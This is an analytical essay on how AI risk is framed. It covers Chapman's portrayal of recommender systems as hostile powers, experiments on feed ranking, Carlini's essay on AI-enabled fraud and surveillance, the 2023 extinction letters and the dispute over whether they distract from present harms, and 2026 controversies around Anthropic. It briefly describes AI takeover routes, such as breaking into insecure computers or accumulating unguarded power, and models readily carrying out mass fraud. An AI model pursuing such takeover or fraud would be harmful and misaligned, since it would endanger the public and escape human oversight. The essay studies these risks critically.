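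Doctorow also calls AI an ordinary technology, like a plugin for a word processor, and says that critics who call it extraordinary are helping its makers sell it. They may be, but that doesn't make the claim false. The plugin comparison also poorly describes language agents, which plan and act for themselves instead of running only when a writer clicks on them.

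## Chapman's "Better without AI": recommender systems described as a hostile power

David Chapman calls AI much worse than extraordinary and wants to shut it down. He earned a doctorate in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1990 and now writes books that he publishes free on the web. In *Better without AI*, Chapman (2023) writes that "the AI apocalypse is now", referring mostly to recommender systems.

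People in AI ethics study how governments and companies use present systems to treat people unfairly, while people in AI safety study how future systems might cause human extinction. Chapman thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss either concern, but he worries more about disasters in between, on the scale of the dictatorships, genocides and world wars of the twentieth century. Most such disasters would count as catastrophic risks in the sense used here, though few would end humanity.

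### Power rather than minds

Chapman thinks stories about a tyrant-like AI are too gripping, because a machine with a mind and a plan makes a good villain. People watching for such a villain may overlook a system that could do great damage without resembling one. In *Fluidity*, the audiobook edition of his work, he argues that superintelligence should scare us only insofar as it gives somebody or something superpowers. The danger is large pools of unchecked power, and who or what uses them matters much less.

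One such pool is the personal information that companies collect by tracking people online. Another is the world's badly protected computers, which the AI breaks into to gain power in many takeover stories. Chapman therefore wants to end digital surveillance and make computers secure by design. This advice is attractive because people can follow it without settling whether machines will ever have goals. A secure power station is harder for a criminal, a foreign army or an AI system to break into.

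Soares would probably reply that a capable system could build up power that nobody had thought to guard, say by earning money or inventing something. If so, guarding the pools of power we know about makes a takeover slower and harder but doesn't rule it out. The account can't leave out intelligence entirely, because intelligence helps turn a little power into a lot.

### Does he mean it literally?

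Chapman warns readers against picturing AI as a tyrant, but describes recommender systems in much the same terms, saying that they recruit people to act on their behalf and reshape society for their own benefit. Chapman says in one chapter that we think so badly about the future because "unimaginably powerful evil artificial intelligences are controlling our brains".

Some of this is plainly exaggerated for effect. Chapman calls the big technology companies "Mooglebook", and one reader who found a disaster scenario absurd discovered in the next chapter that Chapman had made it absurd on purpose. The allegory claim requires this kind of deliberate exaggeration. But Chapman thinks the existing systems could destroy civilisation and that it may already be too late to shut them down, so he doesn't see himself as using fiction to talk about something milder.

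In effect, Chapman argues that it matters less than people think whether the desire language is a figure of speech. Many people reject AI risk because they believe machines can't have real goals or intentions. Chapman replies that agency is "nebulous", and that "subtracting 'real' agency from the scenario doesn't seem to remove the risk". He points readers to a video of white blood cells that look as if they have agency. Few people think a white blood cell wants anything, but it still kills bacteria. He also thinks it is a mistake to treat human-like agency as the only dangerous kind.

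This is close to Dennett's view that ascribing desires is a way of predicting, and it has the same weakness, that some ascriptions predict better than others. "The recommender wants to keep people watching" does well on Bennett's test, which asks whether a system finds a new route to its goal after somebody blocks the old one. If engineers remove political arguments from the feed, the software will find something else that keeps people watching, perhaps cookery or football. "The recommender wants to weaken parliaments" fails the test. Once the political arguments are gone, the software has no tendency to look for another way to weaken parliaments, because its score doesn't depend on what happens to them.

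Chapman is therefore right that a system can do harm without real agency, but it doesn't follow that the system is trying to do all the harm it causes.

### From ranking to failing institutions

In the mechanism Chapman describes, a company records what people click on, and a model uses those records to predict what each person will click on next. The feed puts the items that person is most likely to click on at the top. People chose clicks as the measure, but the rest of the process requires only arithmetic.

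Feedback follows, because each day's clicks become data for the next day's predictions. Doctorow's blog Pluralistic (2026) relays the data scientist Jeff Leek's explanation of how this narrows a varied catalogue of cuisines or musical genres. The software shows the most popular choice more often, so users pick it more often, and eventually one option dominates.

A small difference in taste is enough to produce this. Suppose people click on 10% of the calm posts they see and 12% of the angry ones, and each day the software divides the feed in proportion to the previous day's clicks. If the feed starts half calm and half angry, angry posts make up 55% of it after one day, 86% after ten and 97% after twenty. The feed becomes almost all anger even though nobody asked for that, and the software doesn't need a mind to produce it. Real systems add variety and real people get bored, so real feeds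 rarely become this one-sided.

Chapman recommends an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who has argued that software that maximises clicks over a long period can get more of them by changing people than by studying them, since people with extreme tastes may be easier to predict. The software doesn't need a mind to change people in this way either.

The rest of the mechanism depends on people. Politicians, journalists and ordinary users notice which posts get attention and write more like them. For example, the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports on Facebook's internal documents describe a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. The team attributed the shift to the new ranking. This is the nearest thing to a machine recruiting people to act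 on its behalf, but the minds involved were those of the party's staff.

Chapman thinks the claims that spread most widely then combine into new ideologies, which recommender systems create without anyone designing them. People still have to believe these ideologies and act on them. The believers' quarrels spread into universities, newspapers and governments, which become less and less able to make sense of events or carry out a policy. He considers it likely that AI systems will degrade critical institutions to the point of collapse, and says this is already "well under way".

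The conflict is also profitable, because more engagement means more advertising to sell. An essay in Scientific American describes a cycle in which machine learning gets people to engage more with technology, and the data they generate improves the machine learning. Advertising adds a second cycle, since managers can spend the income on better recommender systems. Chapman's phrase about reshaping society for the machines' benefit is shorthand for this second cycle, but it is shareholders who benefit and managers who decide to reinvest the income.

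The managers also keep the system running, because the company would lose most of its income without it. Their resistance to shutting it down may be as hard to overcome as a machine's, but overcoming it is a job for regulators and courts.

### What experiments on feeds have found

Good evidence supports the early steps. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) asked about 800 Twitter users to rate posts that the company's ranking had selected for them, along with posts they would have seen in chronological order. Among the political posts, 62% of those selected by the ranking expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in chronological order. The software was succeeding by its own measure, but the political posts it selected left users feeling worse about the other side, and users did not prefer them.

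In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested whether seeing angry posts makes readers more hostile. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) installed a browser extension that re-sorted their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that were hostile to the other party or to democracy. The extension moved these posts down for some users, chosen at random, and up for others. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer of the posts made people about two points warmer than a comparison group, and seeing more made them about two points colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change nationwide.

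For *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's own ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Among people used to a chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased their activity and moved some of their opinions to the right. They became about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise the issues that Republicans emphasise. The switch had no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

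Moving people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranking had led people to follow conservative activists and that people kept following them after it was switched off, which is probably why. In an earlier study, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election. The users spent much less time on both platforms, but their polarisation did not measurably change, perhaps partly for the same reason.

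These results support a modest version of Chapman's mechanism. Ranking can select for anger, and what it selects can change how people feel and whom they follow. But an effect of two points out of a hundred is far short of civil war, and nobody knows whether an effect measured over ten days would grow or fade over ten years. The experiments' results on hostility also conflict, perhaps because Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts deliberately, whereas X's ranking mixes them with everything else.

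Such experiments mostly can't test the later steps. Each trial changes some users' feeds and leaves the politicians, newspapers and friends around them as they were. If ranking does its worst damage by changing how parties campaign, that damage affects the comparison group too, so the trial can't detect it. To study it, researchers would need something like a change in ranking that reached some countries years before others. The small effects therefore neither refute nor support Chapman's forecast of collapsing institutions, and "well under way" is much more confident than the evidence allows.

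### Objections from readers

Some of Chapman's most careful critics agree with him that AI is doing harm. In chavenet's *Moderate apocalypses* (2025), a discussion thread on MetaFilter, the reader klangklangston complained that Chapman's account takes an overly online view of human behaviour and underestimates how well people adapt. The experiments partly support this objection, since even people whose feeds changed a good deal changed their minds only a little. klangklangston also thought that Chapman oversold some of his wilder scenarios because he was unwilling to work out how likely they were.

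Another MetaFilter reader, Anonymous Function, objected that Chapman counts corporate behaviour, web advertising and various social ills as "AI". The complaint is fair, since the book proposes to get rid of AI, and a company could give up machine learning, sort posts by number of replies, and still reward quarrels. A third reader asked whether the root evil was capitalism, the explanation Chiang and Stross would have started with.

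Readers in the AI safety community objected instead to Chapman's treatment of alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One reviewer thought he was too quick to dismiss it as abstract and unconcerned with what is plausible, but shared some of his doubts about extinction scenarios. To show what he thinks is wrong with them, Chapman invents one in which an AI rapidly improves itself, solves physics in seconds and kills everyone with tiny machines. The reviewer agreed that this scenario relies on several doubtful assumptions, and was not sure that a more plausible weapon, such as an engineered virus, would make it convincing.

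The reviewer has a point, and Chapman's own example supports it. A recommender system that maximises clicks when its users would rather have something else is pursuing a goal that doesn't match what people intend. Chapman directs his audience to work on "recommender alignment", which he calls analogous to AI alignment. If the simplest such systems already go wrong, theorists have a reason to ask what more capable ones would do.

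The same reviewer saw why the dismissal might be useful. Readers who distrust long chains of deduction may listen to a writer who shares that distrust, and then accept his practical proposals. The reviewer liked those proposals, especially the idea of treating machine-generated content as a consumer hazard, because consumer protection has a record of success. But the reviewer gave Chapman no credit for the tactic because, however useful, it distorts the facts.

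### When a figure of speech misleads

The reviewer was talking about alignment theory, but the principle also applies to the war with the machines. A figure of speech starts to mislead when people draw conclusions from it that they wouldn't draw from a plain description. Nobody objects when a gardener says that ivy is trying to strangle a tree, because listeners know that ivy has no plans, and they would cut it back just the same if the gardener had described how it grows.

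Even people who explain the mechanism well use the shorthand. A few lines after Leek's account of the collapsing catalogue, Pluralistic refers to what a recommender "wants". This does no harm because the explanation comes first, so the reader can translate the verb back into clicks and probabilities. Someone who read the verb before the explanation couldn't do that.

The phrase "recruiting people to act on their behalf" is riskier because it suggests that the software chose these people for a purpose and will replace them if they quit. The Polish party's staff were following their own ambitions under a rule that rewarded negative posts, and a different rule would have rewarded different posts. Anyone who pictures an enemy will look for a way to defeat it, and may not think of asking the company to change the rule.

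This figure of speech can also hide who is responsible. In Crooked Timber's *"The Algorithm" is the only critique of "The Algorithm"*, the anthropologist Nick Seaver says that "the algorithm is a way of talking about Facebook's decisions". Blaming the algorithm is Doctorow's accountability sink again, and Chapman's version goes further. If evil intelligences control our brains, the people who chose to maximise viewing time are victims too. Seaver's correction can go too far, since Facebook's managers didn't decide that a Polish party should turn nasty and may not have foreseen it. But they could measure the result afterwards and decide whether to keep the ranking that produced it.

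Calling present conditions an apocalypse may also mislead people about the future. Interrupted Thoughts' *Dumb Skynet* (2025), a newsletter essay, similarly claims that everything we fear from AI is already happening, but extinction is not. Someone who believes that the war with the machines began years ago, and whose daily life has continued as normal, could reasonably conclude that such wars are survivable.

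Soares and Yudkowsky mean their warning about AI takeover literally, but the online companion to their book also cautions against pictures like Chapman's. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page in that companion, warns against assuming that an AI will behave like either a human or a stereotypical machine. It recommends looking at how the system is made and what it does. Chapman does this for recommender systems, so his explanation of how they work is more useful than his slogans.

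Chapman also openly states his reason for choosing frightening words. One chapter urges readers to give AI a bad public image. He argues that most of the money for AI research comes from the advertising industry, which may be paying mainly to improve its own image, so bad publicity would remove its reason to pay. A commenter on MetaFilter worried about the opposite effect, that the book's frightening talk would serve as marketing for AI. Chapman's plan also looks weaker now that investors and paying customers fund much of the industry. Since he is campaigning, readers have good reason to check whether his words fit the mechanism he describes.

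### Carlini on what sounds like science fiction

Chapman fears that the AI villain fascinates people so much that they overlook other dangers. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, describes the opposite reaction in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), an essay he wrote in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic. He says many reasonable researchers he talks to find the extinction argument too much like dystopian science fiction, and then dismiss a whole range of nearer risks along with it, some of which are already doing damage.

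The distraction claim is that extinction talk gets too much attention, whereas in Carlini's account it makes every other warning less credible. Both could be true, since the same talk could grip newspaper readers and put off engineers. His only evidence is his own conversations and experience. In 2019 he went to a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss its text generator GPT-2, intending to argue that the company's caution was unreasonable. He now says he was right that GPT-2 was too weak to hurt anyone, but wrong about the models that would follow.

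Carlini puts the risks on a single spectrum, ordered by how capable models must be to cause them. When he wrote, he thought email fraud needed models hardly better than existing ones, mass surveillance needed slightly better ones, and mass unemployment needed much better ones. He puts extinction further along the spectrum. He asks people who fear extinction to talk to the public about risks it is willing to hear about, and asks everyone else to see the extinction argument as mostly their own worry taken one step further.

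Carlini's spectrum is diplomatic, but it obscures a difference between his nearer cases and the literal risk argument. In most of the nearer cases, a person gives the order and the model carries it out cheaply. The literal argument is about a system that acts against what people want, which greater capability doesn't produce unless the system also has the wrong goal. A reader who accepts everything he writes about fraud would still need a separate argument about goals to accept the literal risk.

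Chapman's explanation of the nearer risks shows that a warning about AI doesn't need a hostile AI. A criminal has to spend hours or days on research to write a convincing email to one particular victim, so the method is profitable only against rich targets. A language model can do the same research in minutes for a tiny fraction of the cost, which makes almost anyone worth defrauding. Somebody could then train the model further on whichever emails worked, as companies already train chatbots on the answers people prefer. Surveillance was once limited in a similar way, because secret police needed large teams to follow one dissident, and any member of the team might refuse or go to the press.

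Carlini writes that models would "gladly" send one fraudulent email after another, and that "It's just a game to them." Both phrases are anthropomorphic, and neither adds anything to the calculation of costs. He also overstates his case when he says that a ruthless model will never refuse the work, since developers train chatbots to turn down some requests. But a criminal or a government can find a model without that training much more easily than a large staff with no conscience.

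## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that it distracts from present harms

The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms became a subject of public dispute in the spring of 2023, after thousands of people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI.

The first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, it asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to step in if the labs would not. It argued for the pause by asking whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation.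 The first two were already familiar worries, while the last two are about takeover. The letter also called for outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for damage that AI causes.

Nearly 32,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. The institute publicized the signatures of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple. Elon Musk also signed. The institute's founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who helped start Skype (Fortune, 2023).

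The second letter was a single sentence, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May. Its signers agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among them, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of Meta's leaders signed. In the preamble to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped a short text would make it easier.

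The one-sentence statement doesn't mention AI desires or takeover, so someone who feared only that a terrorist might use AI to design a virus could sign it. It also leaves out present harms. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but the signers endorsed only the statement.

### What the critics objected to

The first footnote of the pause letter cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that Blix and Glimmer drew on, as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. In a statement reported in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they had proposed in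 2021. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them and steered the discussion towards imagined "powerful digital minds".

DAIR, Gebru's research institute, published its *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* with a two-sentence summary above it. According to the summary, the harms are real and present, and they "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", so regulators should work on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. This is an objection to wording as well as to priorities. A sentence whose subject is a digital mind leaves out the company that built it, as Seaver had noticed about "the algorithm".

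Mitchell also said, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The article also reported that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the letter's organisers. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society, thought the letter drew attention away from regulation and enforcement needed immediately. She worried that Google and Microsoft would dominate the market and that creative workers would lose their jobs.

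After the extinction statement, the critics said more about the motives of those giving the warnings. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. Gebru, speaking at a conference in June 2023, called such warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and asked why anyone should trust people who switch from praising AI to warning about it. Bender and Alex Hanna replied in Scientific American with a list of harms from existing systems, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and wage theft through management software.

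Bender also made the distraction claim in testimony to Congress, saying that talk of this kind directs attention towards "imaginary scenarios". As the word "imaginary" suggests, the claim often relies on a prior judgement that takeover won't happen. If that judgement is right, any hour a legislator spends on the danger is wasted, whether or not it would have gone to biased software. Someone who doesn't share the judgement has much less reason to mind the diversion, because giving some attention to a real danger could be worthwhile.

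The journal Nature joined the critics in an editorial that June. According to Swoboda and colleagues, it complained that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) quote the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". They were replying to critics who they thought wanted to push the question aside or into the distant future.

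In *AI Risks* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sorted the people warning about AI into three groups: "doomsayers", who fear extinction and talk about safety; "reformers", who study present harms and talk about ethics or integrity; and "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China. They sided with the reformers. They quoted Chiang on capitalism with approval, and saw the dispute as a contest over power and resources as much as over AI.

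Schneier and Sanders made a weaker version of the distraction claim than Bender did. They thought a civilisation should be able to work on more than one problem at a time, and that people who fear AI might kill them later should still demand that it not exploit them now. They worried that apocalyptic forecasts would use up the momentum needed for practical rules. A reader called Medo objected that the essay put the danger in the far future, although many forecasters already expected human-level AI within ten years. The correction is fair, because someone who expects a disaster within ten years is worried about people who are alive today and does not need a philosophy about distant descendants to justify that worry.

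Companies have also used the distraction claim. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made a similar argument. A company that would rather not have rules for its most powerful models can benefit from arguing that such rules are a distraction. This doesn't discredit Gebru or Bender, who have no such models to protect, but commercial interest can motivate either side of the dispute.

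### From four effects to a distraction

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the distraction argument from critics' essays and interviews, because none of the critics had set it out formally. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. He is therefore helping to judge an accusation against his own employer, which is a reason to check the paper's evidence more carefully than usual.

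In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy, while arguing that the industry should regulate itself.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders aim their legislative proposals at AI that may exist in future.

The argument needs a second premise, that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would be a distraction.

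They found no evidence that warnings had caused the investment boom. They added that even if warnings did bring in money, some of it could pay for work on present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that executives like Altman are prominent. But many academics and politicians with nothing to sell also signed the extinction statement, and executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have dominated policy debates by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that executives owe their prominence to money and power, which they would have without any talk of extinction. They concede, though, that executives who lobby for self-regulation can draw attention away from present harms.

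This is reasonable as far as causes go, but the comparison with tobacco also makes the behaviour of AI executives look stranger. If executives usually minimise the dangers of what they sell, it is unusual for several of them to sign a statement about human extinction. Perhaps they signed because they believe it, or perhaps because it is useful to them.

The paper's evidence is weakest on the third effect. Swoboda and colleagues give two examples to show that companies don't consistently steer discussion towards the future. In February 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, took the company's image generator offline and called its biased and historically inaccurate pictures "unacceptable". That July, whistleblowers told the US financial regulator that OpenAI's contracts stopped employees from reporting safety risks. To Swoboda and colleagues, this suggests that the company was trying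 to restrict discussion of all harms.

Neither example settles much. Pichai was responding to a scandal he could hardly ignore, so his response is weak evidence of what Google prefers to talk about when it has a choice. And a company whose contracts keep employees quiet about its existing systems can still speak freely in public about hypothetical ones. A count of the risks that executives bring up in speeches and hearings would be better evidence. Swoboda and colleagues are right in general that frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people tend to ask for more of it.

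On legislation, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses, and California, where the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. California's later laws are a harder test of their argument than these few examples.

The four effects would distract from present harms if extinction and those harms compete for something in fixed supply. A conference has a limited number of sessions and a newspaper has one front page, so extinction can push wage theft out of either. But attention to one danger of a technology may instead make people more curious about its other dangers. Research funding is also less fixed, since a donor who becomes worried about AI can give money that would otherwise have gone to a museum. Swoboda and colleagues still allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data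 would help with a present harm but might do nothing to prevent extinction.

They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. This seems right about the argument as they reconstruct it. But a critic could make a simpler argument that doesn't rely on any of the four effects, as the neuroscientist Blake Richards and three colleagues did in 2023. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so attention tends to gather on the same subjects. If that's correct, extinction could crowd out other subjects without any executive or politician intending it. Whether it does depends on how much attention it draws away from them.

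### Grunewald's count of searches, followers and grants

Much of the data that Swoboda and colleagues rely on comes from Erich Grunewald, who complained in 2023 that people on both sides asserted or denied that talk of extinction distracts from present harms without looking at the evidence. Grunewald works in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the people worried about extinction. His figures stop in late 2023, so they cover only the first months of the dispute.

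Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards, among other sources. Interest in every AI topic rose after ChatGPT came out, so comparing topics directly would be misleading. He used a statistical model in which general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in topics such as copyright, then estimated how much interest in existential risk affected interest in the other topics beyond that. He measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a quantity normally varies.

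In the model, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in copyright was 0.3 lower (95% interval 0.1 to 0.4 lower). Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, was 0.3 higher. Interest in algorithmic bias as a topic was 0.2 higher, but the interval just included zero, as it did for many of the other topics. This is some evidence of crowding out for copyright and of the opposite for some campaigners, with little evidence either way for the rest.

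Researchers known for work on present harms also gained Twitter followers, at least as fast during the wave of extinction coverage as before it. Three of them, including Bender, had a jump in followers around that time.

Grants for work on present harms showed no sign of shrinking. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after both open letters, it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. It also raised its support for Gebru's institute from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but did not say over how many years.

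Some evidence suggested that attention to existential risk did crowd out present harms. At the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Grunewald compared this to a climate change summit leaving out litter because litter is a local problem. But a summit has a fixed number of roundtables, so it is the kind of place where we'd expect crowding out.

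Grunewald rightly said that each strand of his evidence was weak. His search model assumes that nothing else pushes interest in two topics up or down together, which he admits is probably false. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so those made in August 2023 may reflect what their staff thought before the letters. The biggest difficulty is that interest in present harms could have grown and still been held back by the warnings. If a newspaper's stories about biased software went from 10 a month to 15, they might have gone to 20 had nobody mentioned extinction. His figures make it hard to believe that the warnings caused interest in present harms to collapse, but they don't rule out a modest loss.

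Extinction warnings now reach a much larger audience. More than 134,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, over four times as many as signed the pause letter. View counts have grown even more. When the researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views, according to Fortune (2026). A similar post by Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, passed 100 million views within days.

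A jump that size makes a better test than anything in 2023. If attention to AI were a fixed quantity, coverage of deepfakes and biased software should have fallen sharply that September. Anyone with a newspaper archive could check by counting the articles in the weeks before and after. This would measure press coverage but not what readers worry about. Researchers in Zurich have tested by experiment whether a warning changes an individual's worries.

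### Who gets heard

The critics' best argument may be about who shapes coverage of technology, rather than about distraction. In a letter that Gebru signed, digital-rights advocates from around the world complained that "tech CEOs and their public relations departments" had for too long defined how the media cover technology, while the harms fell mostly on communities like their own. According to Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, the signers had experienced discrimination by AI systems and surveillance by governments.

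This could be true even if present harms received more attention every year. A legislator might hold ten hearings on biased hiring software and invite only the companies that sell it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that many people besides executives signed the extinction statement, including academics, politicians and people from civil society, but signing a statement is not the same as being consulted. Grunewald's follower counts show that the critics had a growing audience, and Bender testified, but neither fact shows how often a warehouse worker or a wrongly arrested man gets to testify. People harmed by a system also often know things about it that its designers don't, so leaving them out makes policy worse as well as unfair.

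Some people in both camps saw no need to choose between the risks. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, promoted a statement on AI harms that Gebru also signed. She cited a working group's view that both present-day harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" deserved urgent attention, VentureBeat reported. From the other side, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Time, 2023) that taking extinction seriously was no reason to stop talking about present harms.

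### What a warning might sell

Gebru and Baker had accused the people issuing warnings of self-interest, and by 2026 a standard response to anything an AI company said about danger was to call it marketing. But people who say this have different ideas about which product is being marketed.

In the original version of the charge, the warning advertises the technology, because a machine that could end humanity sounds worth paying for. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement, which counts a little against this, because Meta was selling AI too and would have had the same reason to sign if such warnings were good publicity. More recently, some investors have complained that the warnings are bad for business. One of them, quoted by Fortune (2026), blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for feeding the public's dislike of AI, which has contributed to opposition to new data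 centres. However, a warning could put off people who live near a data centre and still impress investors.

Another version is that the warning advertises the company as careful. When Anthropic loosened its central safety policy in February 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. She also made the distraction claim, arguing that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary harms, such as chatbot errors.

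The investor David Sacks makes a third version of the charge, that the warnings are a lobbying tactic. According to Fortune, he accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic frightens the government into making rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Schneier and Sanders had said something similar about OpenAI and Meta in 2023. These versions need different evidence, because a warning that made every AI product less popular would be a poor advertisement for the technology but could still help one company hire worried researchers or keep out smaller rivals.

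### Coxon's resignation

Coxon's post is the most useful recent evidence about sincerity, because he left Anthropic two months before he would have started to own any of his shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns*). He blamed Anthropic and its competitors alike, according to Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

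This is hard to explain as salesmanship. Someone who wanted to profit from hype would have waited two months. Coxon may have gained in other ways, such as fame, but he couldn't have known that his post would reach so many more people than earlier ones. When Mrinank Sharma left the same company in February 2026, his warning that "the world is in peril" reached about a million people in two days.

So Coxon probably meant what he wrote. But the people who resign over a danger are likely to be the most worried people at a company, so his sincerity doesn't show what Anthropic's managers believe, or why its press office words a warning as it does. It also doesn't show that he is right, since people have given up more than shares for beliefs that turned out to be false.

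Reporters have found that he wasn't alone. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentions critics who think companies are hyping their products to raise valuations, and replies that dozens of insiders its reporters had spoken to over several months sounded "increasingly spooked". It would be difficult to get that many employees to fake the same fear for months. The companies could still be hyping their products, because a marketing department can easily use the staff's honest fear.

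Anthropic's answer to Coxon fits the idea that a reputation for candour is worth money. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks". The company defended itself against Coxon's warning by pointing to its own warnings. But an honest company would probably have said much the same, so the reply doesn't help us decide.

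*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after the post. A slowdown would hurt sales if governments agreed to it, but if they are unlikely to agree, a chief executive risks little by asking.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising more than $81 billion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. They say the company "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to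 *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Hendrycks helped organise the statement, so this figure comes from the organisers.

In 2023 Amodei signed the extinction statement from the center whose director later led a campaign against his company, Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the campaign as part of a wider split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it.

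The signers include people from the different camps of 2023. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as ranging from Nobel laureates to people who want faster AI development. Soares and Tegmark signed, as did Rumman Chowdhury, whom Schneier and Sanders had named as a reformer, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, a critic of the ideas behind much of the safety movement. Huw Price, who had answered Nature's editorial, also signed.

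Soares firmly believes in AI takeover, and he has also signed a statement accusing a company of using safety as a brand. In 2023, though, people often treated the claim that takeover warnings were marketing as a reason not to believe them.

The statement is still weak evidence about what Anthropic's managers believe. Most of the signers have no access to the company's private discussions, and a thousand signatures from people who have read the same public documents aren't a thousand independent pieces of evidence. Some signers also have their own reasons to oppose Anthropic. For example, George Hotz and Igor Babuschkin run AI companies, and others campaign for a pause.

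We'd also expect the conduct the signers complain about whether or not a company believed its own warnings. A company that thought they were nonsense would race because it saw no danger. One that believed them might race as well if it thought a less careful rival would otherwise get there first, which is the excuse Blix and Glimmer heard from the oil industry. The loosened safety policy is better evidence of insincerity, since a company that only wanted the reputation would drop a promise once keeping it hurt its business. But competition puts the same pressure on sincere people, who can persuade themselves that the promise was a mistake.

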